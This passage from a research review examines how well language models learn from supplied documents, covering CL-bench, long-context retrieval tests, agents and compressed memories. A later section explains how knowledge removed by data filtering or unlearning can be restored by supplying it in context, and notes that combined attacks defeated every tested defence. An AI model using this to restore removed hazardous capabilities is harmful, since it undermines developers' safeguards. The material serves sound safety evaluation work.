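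These methods test slightly different things. Invented material gives the cleanest test because no model can have been trained on it. Altered material contradicts what the model learned in training. If a text redefines momentum, a model that uses the real definition fails the task, and it may fail because it has learned physics well. Obscure material is the most realistic, but some of it may already have been in the training data, and more of it will be as developers train new models. The benchmark itself could also end up in training data, because web crawlers can collect it even though its licence permits only evaluation.

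The score of under 1 per cent without the documents comes from GPT-5.1, which solved 0.9 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. Stored knowledge may still contribute to the answers without raising this score much, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. A model that met half the criteria from memory would solve almost none of the tasks.

With the documents, GPT-5.1 solved the most, at 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1 per cent. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1 per cent. According to Dou and colleagues, it failed to stay coherent over long chains of reasoning and broke rules that the documents plainly stated. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer helped only a little, since it solved 21.2 per cent even at its lowest reasoning setting.

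GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. Dou and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90 per cent of the time, and that human annotators found it accurate on more than 90 of 100 answers. If those figures refer to whole answers, they are weaker evidence of accurate grading than they seem. Most answers fail, so a grader that failed every answer without reading it would agree with GPT-5.1 more than 80 per cent of the time.

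No person has taken the test under comparable conditions, so it is unclear whether 23.7 per cent is a poor result or a respectable one. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the contexts already know the material, while a novice may lack the background to use it. MTOB does have a human comparison, but it comes from a single learner, so neither benchmark provides much evidence about uplift.

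### What a failed task conceals

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, also reports CL-bench results as the percentage of tasks fully solved. But *ContextGuard* (2026) notes that a few scattered misses can make an answer fail even when its main reasoning is correct.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, measured how often this happens by running GPT-5.1 on the benchmark at its medium setting. The model solved 22.55 per cent of the tasks but met 76 per cent of the individual criteria. If it had met each criterion independently with that probability, it would have solved only about 1 per cent of tasks with the average number of criteria, 16.6. Its misses must therefore have been concentrated in some of the answers.

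Zhong and colleagues overstate how close most of the failures came when they call them near misses. In 281 tasks, about a fifth of all the failures, the answer missed exactly one criterion. Allowing one miss per task would raise the share solved from 23 to about 37 per cent. GPT-5.1's answers to the tasks it failed met about 64 per cent of the criteria on average, which is a substantial part of the work but not close to all of it.

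Zhong and colleagues then sorted the criteria into two groups. Some check content, meaning the facts and conclusions in the answer. Others check what they call local specifications, the rules in the context about how to produce a valid answer. In one of their examples, a 40,000-token context describes a stream of numbered events, and the user asks the model to log anything unusual. Under the rules in the context, the log must contain a particular warning label if a number is missing from the sequence. A model that notices the gap but leaves out the label fails the task, even though its content is correct.

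In the 281 cases where only one criterion was missed, that criterion was a local specification 75.3 per cent of the time. Only 23.3 per cent of the specifications could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5 per cent could be traced to something in the task or its context. The note on page 301 of the Harrow 40's manual is a local specification of this kind.

Models have trouble with the facts as well as the rules. GPT-5.1 met 76.7 per cent of the specification criteria and a slightly lower share of the content criteria, 73.4 per cent. Specifications account for more of the failures mainly because they make up 55.4 per cent of all criteria, while content makes up 22.6 per cent. The remaining criteria were too ambiguous to classify.

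How much a missed specification matters depends on the rule. A wrong label would break a program that reads the log, but it would hardly bother a human reader and wouldn't matter at all to someone who wanted only the substance of the answer. But few specifications are that cosmetic. About 70 per cent concern checks and special cases, things the answer must not include or do, or the order of steps, and only about 4 per cent concern tone and exact wording. All-or-nothing scoring therefore gives no credit for a good deal of useful work, but it also catches omissions that would spoil a real procedure.

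### Writing the rules out first

Zhong and colleagues tested their diagnosis by having GPT-5.1 read the context and list every requirement a valid answer would have to meet before it answered. The model then wrote a draft with the list in view, checked it against each item and fixed what it had missed. It never saw the graders' criteria, but it was given examples from other tasks of what such a list should look like. With this method it solved 28.14 per cent of tasks, up from 22.55 per cent, and it still solved 26.67 per cent without the examples.

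| What the model had to learn | Tasks solved: direct answer (%) | Tasks solved: list first (%) | Criteria met: direct answer (%) | Criteria met: list first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge of a field | 23.8 | 31.7 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| A system of rules | 23.2 | 25.2 | 73.0 | 76.7 |
| A procedure | 21.1 | 29.2 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| Laws inferred from data, or the behaviour of a simulation | 18.2 | 21.2 | 69.9 | 79.1 |

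Most of the improvement came from the list itself. When the model wrote the list and then answered, with no checking or repair, it scored 26.09 per cent. When the researchers swapped in a list from a different task, the score fell to 19.8 per cent, below that of a direct answer, so the benefit came from the list's content and not just from the extra computation. Asking the model to criticise its own answer without a list made almost no difference. The twelve existing methods they tried also made almost no difference, and the best of them scored 23.33 per cent. Several of these methods retrieve or reorganise parts of the context, and retrieval tends to miss rules that do not resemble the question.

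This fits the experience with Zhuang. In both cases the model could use many of the rules once something had singled them out, but it often failed to use them unprompted. GPT-5.1 also failed to meet some requirements it had already found. Of the criteria it still missed after writing its list, 83 per cent were at least partly on the list.

The method also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent, and that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1 to 19.4 per cent. All three models gained between 5 and 6.2 points with no change to their weights, so their direct scores understated what they could do with a document. In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues described 28.14 per cent as the best result on CL-bench. That score comes from a model released in November 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it should be read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

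### What transfers well and what transfers poorly

Models make good use of vocabulary and worked examples that closely resemble the question. In the Kalamang tests, vocabulary and worked examples accounted for nearly all of the gain. Models also do comparatively well with stated facts and provisions, especially when the document is organised for looking things up. Every model that Dou and colleagues tested solved more than 29 per cent of the CL-bench tasks that involve applying a legal code or regulation, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent.

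The field of knowledge seems to matter less than how the model has to use it. CL-bench has another group of legal tasks, in which the model advises on a complicated situation. It has to work out who the parties are, weigh the evidence and reason from general principles. All the models did worse on these tasks, and for Qwen 3 Max the difference was more than 25 points. A test's estimate of how well models learn law from a document would therefore depend heavily on which group of tasks it sampled.

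Models learn unfamiliar formal systems poorly from supplied documents. Most models solved fewer than 15 per cent of the tasks built on invented mathematics, although these tasks, like those built on regulations, state their rules explicitly. A plausible explanation is that regulations are written in ordinary language and use ideas the model already has, such as deadlines and exemptions, while a new mathematical system requires it to apply unfamiliar definitions through many steps, where one mistake ruins the result. Nobody has tested this by varying the familiarity of the ideas while holding the number of steps fixed.

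Models usually find it even harder to work out regularities that the document never states. GPT-5.1 solved 16.8 per cent of the tasks based on observational records, and most of the other models solved fewer than 12 per cent. Models did better with experimental data, perhaps because an experiment varies one thing at a time, which leaves the model less to infer.

Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in failed answers, many of which had more than one. Between 55 and 66 per cent of each model's failed answers ignored something in the context, and the models that solved more tasks did this less often. Between 60 and 66 per cent used something from the context incorrectly, and the better models had no clear advantage in this respect. Strong models at the end of 2025 thus outperformed weak ones partly because they overlooked less of the document, but all of them commonly had difficulty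 using it correctly.

How the material is organised also matters. A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), replaces manuals and legal codes with everyday records such as group chats, scattered notes and exercise logs. Ten models solved an average of 13.8 per cent of its 405 tasks. The best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3 per cent, a smaller share than the older GPT-5.1 solved on the original benchmark, even though the new tasks have fewer criteria to meet. The two sets of tasks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but context length does not seem to explain the low scores, as it had no strong relation to them. In group chats, the models often confused who had said what, or whom a message referred to. To plan a book club's dinner from its chat history, for instance, a model had to follow changes of date and venue across many messages and work out which plan was final.

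## Does a longer context window let a model learn more?

The inputs in CL-bench average 10,400 tokens, about 1 per cent of the million-token windows that several developers now offer. A model with such a window can accept that much text, but it may not be able to find a particular line in it, or combine that line with others and apply them.

The whole Harrow 40 manual fits in a window of 200,000 tokens, but to clear fault 17 the model has to find three separate passages and combine them. Suppose it finds each passage with probability r and, once it has all three, applies them correctly with probability a. If these events are independent, its chance of giving the right repair is r³a. With r = 0.96 and a = 0.25, the chance is about 22 per cent, and perfect retrieval would raise it only to 25 per cent. With r = 0.4 and a = 0.9, the chance is about 6 per cent, and raising r to 0.96 would bring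 it to 80 per cent. Finding and applying passages are less separate in real models, but most long-context scores are closer to r than to r³a.

### Thousands of worked examples

Worked examples of a single task are a convenient way to fill a long window, because a researcher can add more and measure how the score changes. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested this on five classification tasks with several models of about 7 billion weights. In one, Banking-77, the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories, such as "lost or stolen card". Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with an 80,000-token window by an average of 36.8 points across the five tasks. On most tasks, accuracy kept rising or levelled off as the researchers added examples, and it never fell much.

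Larger models had less to gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B received up to 3,000 examples of a task with 151 categories, and their accuracy levelled off fairly early. Part of the improvement came from learning which category names were allowed. Bertsch and colleagues also note that Agarwal and colleagues (2024) saw gains from many examples with Gemini 1.5, on both writing and classification tasks.

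Such gains have two plausible explanations. The model might use all the examples together to learn the boundaries between categories, much as it would in training. Or a longer list might just be more likely to contain an example that closely resembles the question.

Bertsch and colleagues separated these by restricting attention. Normally each example can draw on every earlier one, but they limited each to its neighbours and a fixed block at the start, while the question could still draw on everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95 per cent of the accuracy of full attention. The model therefore made little use of connections between distant examples. It did need some connections between nearby ones, since accuracy was close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten. Sorting the examples by category, so that each one's neighbours shared its category, lowered accuracy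 by 25.7 points on the 151-category task with 1,169 examples.

A comparison with retrieval also favours the second explanation. When the prompt held only one example, choosing it by keyword search instead of at random improved accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples the advantage was 4.9 points, presumably because a random sample of that size already contains examples similar to most questions.

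Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, covered more kinds of task. They tested 12 models on 21 tasks, supplying between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens of examples. As examples were added, classification improved steadily, and summarisation improved by smaller and smaller amounts. Translation gained little, and scientific and symbolic reasoning had no consistent trend. Mathematics improved only when the examples showed the working and the model was already strong.

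They then measured how much each task depended on examples similar to the question. They scored the model once without the 10 per cent of examples most like the question and once without the 10 per cent least like it, then divided the second score by the first. If a model scores 60 without the most similar examples and 75 without the least similar, the ratio is 1.25. The ratio was high for classification and close to 1 for most other tasks. On two classification tasks, using only the most similar 10 per cent of examples gave almost the same accuracy as using the full set.

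Zou and colleagues call the tasks with a ratio near 1 "all-sample" tasks, because they think a model has to learn from every example to do well on these tasks. But the ratio would also be near 1 if the examples made no difference. That seems to be the better explanation for some of these tasks, since new examples helped little more than repeats of old ones.

| Model | Kind of task | Score with 1,000 tokens of examples | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
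|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | Similar examples matter | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | "All-sample" | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar examples matter | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | "All-sample" | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | Similar examples matter | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | "All-sample" | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

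All three models accept 128,000 tokens, but at that length two of them lost most of their ability on the second kind of task. Llama repeated itself in its mathematical working and gave 42 as the number of ways to choose two things from nine, though it had correctly answered 36 when the input was shorter. Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama's developer fine-tuned it on too few very long texts. These models are old, and the researchers ran the large ones at reduced precision to save memory, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail. Even so, an evaluator who supplied only the longest set of examples would have badly underestimated what Llama could do.

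### Half the grammar and all of it

A thousand examples of one task are repetitive, and each page of a book might be expected to add something new. The developer MiniMax tested this with the Kalamang grammar when it released its model MiniMax-Text-01. It gave several models half the book, in a prompt of about 81,000 tokens, and then the whole book, in one of about 133,000. Both prompts also contained 375 translated sentences. These are the chrF scores for translation into Kalamang:

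| Model | No documents | Half the book | Whole book | Change from half to whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 | −2.5 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 | −0.1 |

The first 81,000 tokens raised the score by an average of 37 points, and the next 52,000 by 1.5. There were only 50 test sentences in each direction, so the individual differences in the last column are too small to rely on. However, Qwen-Long clearly got worse at translating into English when it was given the whole book instead of half. Its score fell from 53.1 to 32.2 on BLEURT, a metric that uses a trained model to score how close two sentences are in meaning.

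The second half of the book may have been more useful than the test suggests. Both prompts included the translated sentences, the kind of material that helped most in the earlier Kalamang tests. The half-book prompt also probably contained selected pages. The benchmark includes a shortened grammar of about 50,000 tokens, which has a grammar table and many word translations, according to *SIEVE* (2026). If MiniMax used this version, the omitted pages were less relevant. The test therefore shows diminishing returns from a single book on a single task. A second book on a different part of a problem could add as much as the first.

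### Finding an item and following a trail

In the simplest long-context test, the model must retrieve one out-of-place sentence hidden in a large amount of irrelevant text. CodingFleet compares this to using a search bar. The question and the hidden sentence usually share distinctive words, so the task resembles looking up "fault 17" in the manual's table.

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) makes a passage harder to find by adding near-duplicates. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user has made similar requests several times, and it must reproduce one particular reply. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Searching for "tapirs" would find every such poem, so the model must also track their order. Developers usually report the version with eight near-duplicates. The model can still answer by copying a passage from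 the conversation, without using any information in that passage.

GraphWalks tests whether a model can connect pieces of information. The input is a long list of links between named points, and in one version the model performs a breadth-first search, finding every point one step from the start, then every point two steps away, and so on. If the list contains "A to B", "A to C", "B to D" and "C to E", then D and E are two steps from A, although no single link connects either of them to A. An early mistake carries into the later steps. This is closer to using a manual whose pages refer to one another, but the links have no meaning, and the model already knows the procedure, so it doesn't have to learn a new one from the text.

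A model can be much better at retrieving information from its context than at learning from it. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 98.2 per cent on MRCR with inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The same model solved only 18.1 per cent of the tasks in CL-bench, whose inputs are not much longer on average. CL-bench's strict marking accounts for some of this gap, but many of the failed answers misused information in the documents, which better retrieval would not have prevented.

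A model with a low MRCR score may still be able to use a long document, because few manuals contain eight nearly identical passages that differ mainly in their order. A model that often returns the wrong tapir poem may have no trouble finding the only table that mentions fault 17.

### Scores at a million tokens

Developers have recently improved retrieval much more than they have enlarged the window. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent on eight-item MRCR with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. The figures below for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also come from OpenAI, via CodingFleet.

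| Model | MRCR, 256,000–512,000 tokens (%) | MRCR, 512,000–1 million tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

GPT-5.4 already accepted about a million tokens, so anyone judging by window size would have expected it to handle a long collection nearly as well as Astra. Models from other developers differed just as widely. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports scores of 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and 24.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

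A newer model can also be worse at retrieval than its predecessor. All Things How reports figures from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, which both have million-token windows. Opus 4.7 solved 87.6 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 80.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. But on MRCR, a retrieval test, Opus 4.7 scored 32.2 per cent at a million tokens, compared with 78.3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

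Fewer recent scores measure how well models combine information. OpenAI's long-context results for GPT-6 Astra cover MRCR but not GraphWalks. As of May 2026, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* listed 80.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 45.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, on graphs longer than 128,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had similar MRCR scores near a million tokens, 78.3 and 74.0 per cent, but were 16 points apart on GraphWalks. The comparison is loose because the inputs had different lengths. Opper, a company that offers access to many developers' models, lists 81 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on a test of long-context reasoning, well below the model's MRCR scores.

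The newest models have been tested on more realistic work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a legal test in which a model has to find the relevant facts in a set of documents, apply them to a detailed brief and meet every requirement. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Yet Fable leads Astra by 65 to 62 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI chose which results to publicise, but if this one holds up, a general ranking is a poor guide to which model does best with a set of documents.

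### Full context or retrieval

A user doesn't have to put everything in the window. Retrieval costs less and, in Lee and colleagues' tests, did about as well as reading the whole collection. The experiments with many examples suggest that this will hold when most of the benefit comes from a few passages similar to the question, because a search program can supply those and leave out the rest with little loss. It is less likely to hold when the answer depends on a passage like the note on page 301.

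Testing only with retrieval measures the search program and the model together. A poor search program can make a capable model look incapable, and a user could replace that program with a better one. Testing only with the full text can also underestimate the model, because it may do worse with the whole collection than with a good selection from it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.6 on the "all-sample" tasks with 128,000 tokens of examples and 56.4 with 16,000.

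Giving the model the full text costs even less per question when a user asks many questions about it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for text that its servers still hold from an earlier request, a twentieth of the standard input price. Including the Harrow 40's manual with each further question would therefore cost about 6 cents.

### Agents that open files

An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and choosing its next step based on the results. Given the manual as a file, it might look up fault 17, read on page 212 that the reference tile is at fault, and then search for "tile" and "shutter". The last search could find the note on page 301 because the agent searched for words that were not in the technician's question.

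An agent can also work through more material than fits in one window. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its window fills up and search the text of earlier windows. Previous models relied on summaries of their work, which could leave out details such as why a fix had failed.

The two Claude models give some indication of how much this matters. Opus 4.7's MRCR score at a million tokens was less than half that of Opus 4.6, but its score on BrowseComp, where an agent searches the web for hard-to-find answers, was only slightly lower, at 79.3 per cent compared with 83.7. All Things How labels the BrowseComp test "10M token", ten times the models' context window. An agent reads a few pages at a time, so it seldom has to find one line among a million tokens. The two tests differ in other ways, so a stricter comparison would give one model the same documents and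 questions, once with all the text in context and once with an agent reading a few pages at a time.

An evaluator who tests only by pasting in documents could therefore conclude from Opus 4.7's retrieval score that it can't handle large collections, when the same model might handle them well with a file search. Testing only with agents can also mislead, because an agent that never opens page 301 can fail even if the model could have applied the note.

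### Documents compressed into memory

A document can also be compressed into something much smaller than its text. As a transformer processes text, it stores each token's key and value vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, it takes up 84 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced it with a much smaller set of key and value vectors, which they trained for one document and could then load for any question about it. The model's weights stayed fixed. Training these vectors to predict the document's text worked badly: they reproduced the document perfectly, but the model gave poor answers to other kinds of question. So the researchers had the model read short pieces of the document and write questions and answers about them. They then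 trained the vectors, Z, to minimise

Σ D(P(next token | piece, conversation so far) ‖ P_Z(next token | conversation so far)),

where the sum runs over all the tokens of these conversations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The training thus pushes the model with the small memory to respond as it would with the relevant piece in front of it.

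With the compressed memory, the model answered questions about medical records and research papers as well as it did when reading the full text. The memory needed as little as a tenth of the storage for medical records and a hundredth for research papers, while existing compression methods began to lose quality when they halved the storage. Eyuboglu and colleagues also combined separately trained memories of two companies' annual reports. Without further training, the model answered questions that needed both reports better than it did when it read as much of their text as fit in its context window.

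The method also let a model use a text longer than its context window. The Kalamang grammar, in a version with all its typesetting commands, is 484,000 tokens long. A Llama model with 8 billion weights and a 128,000-token window scored 11.0 chrF points higher with a compressed memory of the whole file than when it read the first 130,000 tokens. It did about as well with the compressed memory as when it read a 60,000-token selection that people had made for the translation task. Compressing the whole file therefore made manual selection unnecessary, but didn't improve on its results.

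Training one such memory took about half an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. It also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which people have when a developer publishes the weights but not when they use an ordinary chat service. When the weights are published, the stated window therefore does not limit how much text a determined user can supply. An evaluator who tests only documents that fit in the window may miss what the model could do with a larger library.

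Testing only the compressed form carries a different risk, because the result depends heavily on the training method. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced a single general instruction for writing questions with five kinds of instruction, the Kalamang score rose from 24.1 to 32.0. An evaluator who had used the single instruction could easily have blamed the model for the lower score.

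## Why can a test of the weights alone miss a hazardous capability?

A closed-book test is cheap to run, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose which documents to supply or in what form. It is also the obvious way to check data filtering, in which a developer removes documents on a chosen subject from the training data before training the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that most leading developers do at least some of this filtering. But if the filtered model does no better than guessing on closed-book questions about a dangerous subject, that doesn't show that the developer has removed the dangerous capability, because the model may still be able to learn the subject from documents supplied to it.

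### The missing premise

Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Without documents, the model fails questions about a hazardous subject.
2. A model that fails these questions does not have the knowledge they ask for.
3. A model that does not have the knowledge a task requires cannot help anyone with the task.
4. Therefore the model cannot help anyone with tasks that require this knowledge.

A model can have knowledge in its weights or in its context window. Failing a closed-book test, where the model is given no documents, shows at most that the knowledge is missing from its weights. The model may still be able to help with a hazardous task if it is given a document that contains the knowledge.

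The conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody who would misuse the model can supply the knowledge in a form the model can use. That is, S(W, D) must be low for every collection of documents D that such a person could obtain. A low S(W, ∅) does not establish this. The assumption may hold for knowledge that is secret or that exists only as the practical skill of people who have done the work. For knowledge that anyone can download, it holds only if the model cannot use that knowledge.

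A good way to test whether supplied documents can make up for missing knowledge is to use models that lack one subject but have kept their other skills. Researchers can make these models by filtering the subject out of the training data, or by unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. If such a model does as well as an ordinary one when both have the same documents, the documents made up for what it lacked.

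### Cats, tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge from a model cannot by itself prevent the model from using it. Their example is a model that knows six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. In this example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

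Suppose the developer does not want the model to reason about tigers and removes the concept completely. The model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean. The developer cannot remove "big" and "striped" as well without damaging what the model knows about zebras, which is permitted. A user can therefore write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ the removed material, they expect that

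M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂),

so that with the right prompt the altered model responds much as the original did.

Better unlearning would not solve the problem. Exact unlearning, the most thorough kind possible, produces a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained from the start without the removed data. But a model that has never met the word "tiger" can still understand a definition of it if it knows the words in the definition. The argument therefore applies equally to data filtering. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Developers can do this only while they run the model themselves, so they lose the option once they publish the weights.

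The paper contains no experiments, and its example is easy because the definition of a tiger is a single sentence of familiar words. A real capability might depend on hundreds of definitions that refer to one another. CL-bench's results on invented mathematics suggest that models often fail to apply unfamiliar definitions even when the document states them all.

The example also assumes that the forbidden concept shares its parts with permitted ones, which will be truer of some subjects than others. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on text from which they had removed medical material, in some cases down to individual tokens. The largest models scored about chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Those trained with token filtering did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. When a health question contained medical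 words, the filtered models repeated them but almost always misused them. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Such a model might gain little from a medical paper, because it would have to learn much of the vocabulary from the paper itself. However, these models are very small, and even an unfiltered model of that size would probably gain little from a difficult paper.

### What a wrong answer shows

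Inferring missing knowledge from a failed question has its own problems, which are easiest to see in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li and colleagues published it in 2024, and researchers commonly use it to test filtered and unlearned models. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has four-option multiple-choice questions. Specialists wrote them as proxies that test facts related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves. The questions measure factual knowledge, so a model could answer all of them without being able to carry out any task.

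A model can also answer many of them without the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and picks the longest option for the rest. If the trick works equally well on the questions it doesn't know, its score is

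k + 0.46(1 − k).

The model then needs to know only about 7 per cent of the answers to score 50 per cent. If it guessed at random instead, it would need to know a third of them.

O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side, so the model cannot pick the longest one. Instead, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, adjust for the answer's length, and compare the results.

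These changes prevent a test from overstating a model's knowledge, but a test can also understate it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) explains that a model may choose a wrong answer on WMDP because unlearning removed the knowledge, because it only changed which option the model ranks highest, or because it damaged the model so badly that it can no longer write a coherent answer to anything. Two unlearned models with the same multiple-choice score can differ considerably when they have to answer in their own words.

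Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured how much detail a model can still give when its multiple-choice score is no better than chance. They applied RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal vectors for a chosen subject, to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. Its multiple-choice score on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2 to 22.9 per cent, slightly below chance. They then asked the questions without the answer options, and three other models judged whether the responses contained specific, usable detail. On 142 questions whose correct answers would contain such detail, at least one judge found some in 38.7 per cent of the unlearned model's responses, compared with 88.7 per cent for the original model. This estimate is generous because a single judge was enough to count a response, and some of the detail was probably wrong. Even so, a model that scores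 at chance on a multiple-choice test may still give a good deal of specific detail when asked open questions.

### Filtered models with and without the abstract

Deep Ignorance is the most direct test of whether a model trained on filtered text can use the missing knowledge when a document supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in the filtering of their training text.

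To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the proxy subjects. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the same rule in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it labelled harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96 per cent. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

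Both filters worked well by the usual standards. The filtered models scored at chance on questions that did not show the answer options together, and lower than the unfiltered model on the 868 harder multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall decline in tests of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the proxy subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods, which alter a model after it has been trained. This was also a demanding test of the weights alone. A developer with these results could reasonably have believed that the capability was absent and would be hard to restore.

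For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions once without the abstracts and once with the relevant abstract in its context window. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well with the abstracts.

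The abstracts came from the same collection of documents as the fine-tuning text. The filtered models therefore gained a great deal from reading material in that collection but little from training on it, although the two tests used different questions.

Circuit breaking, another kind of protection, did affect the open-book scores. It trains a model so that text on a chosen subject produces internal vectors unrelated to the ones it used to produce, while text on other subjects produces nearly the same vectors as before. This disrupts the processing of the subject whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when the supplied abstract contained the answer. The researchers therefore recommend using circuit breaking and filtering together, but every defence they tested failed when they combined several attack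 methods.

### What one abstract can show

The open-book result disproves the general claim that a model without stored knowledge of a subject cannot answer questions about it, but it doesn't show that a filtered model can learn a hazardous skill from documents. The models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Each one had a single abstract to read, and the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The model only had to look up a fact, like the meaning of fault 17, and never needed anything like the note on page 301.

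Harder tasks might bring back the difference between filtered and unfiltered models. Suppose that answering a question requires the supplied passage and b background facts that the passage doesn't state, and that a model can recall each fact with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it can recall all of them is pᵇ. If filtering has reduced p from 0.98 to 0.8, the reduction makes no difference when b is 0. When b is 5, the unfiltered model can recall all the facts 90 per cent of the time, and the filtered model 33 per cent. The abstract questions were written to keep b close to zero. It would be much larger for a long technical paper written for specialists, though a user could reduce it by adding a textbook.

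O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that someone who can find a document for the model can also read it, so the model may add little. The objection is especially strong for their own test, because the questions were meant to be trivial even for a non-expert with the abstract. The filtered models' good scores are therefore no evidence of uplift. Measuring uplift would require tasks that a person could not do with the documents alone, and filtering could have a larger or smaller effect on those tasks than it had here.

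### Models trained not to remember

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed a much broader kind of knowledge. A program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and so on in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but got a new one in the next document. The model could therefore learn from each document how people and places were related, but it could not build up facts about a particular person across documents. The program missed 10 to 13 per cent of the names. For every model trained on this text, the researchers trained a second model of the same design on the original text.

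They tested the models on several sets of questions, including SQuAD, which asks about short passages from Wikipedia. These are the percentages of correct answers on SQuAD, with the open-book gain in percentage points:

| Weights and training tokens | Names in the training text | Without the passage (%) | With the passage (%) | Open-book gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million, 2.5 billion tokens | Kept | 11.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
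| 135 million, 2.5 billion tokens | Replaced | 0.4 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
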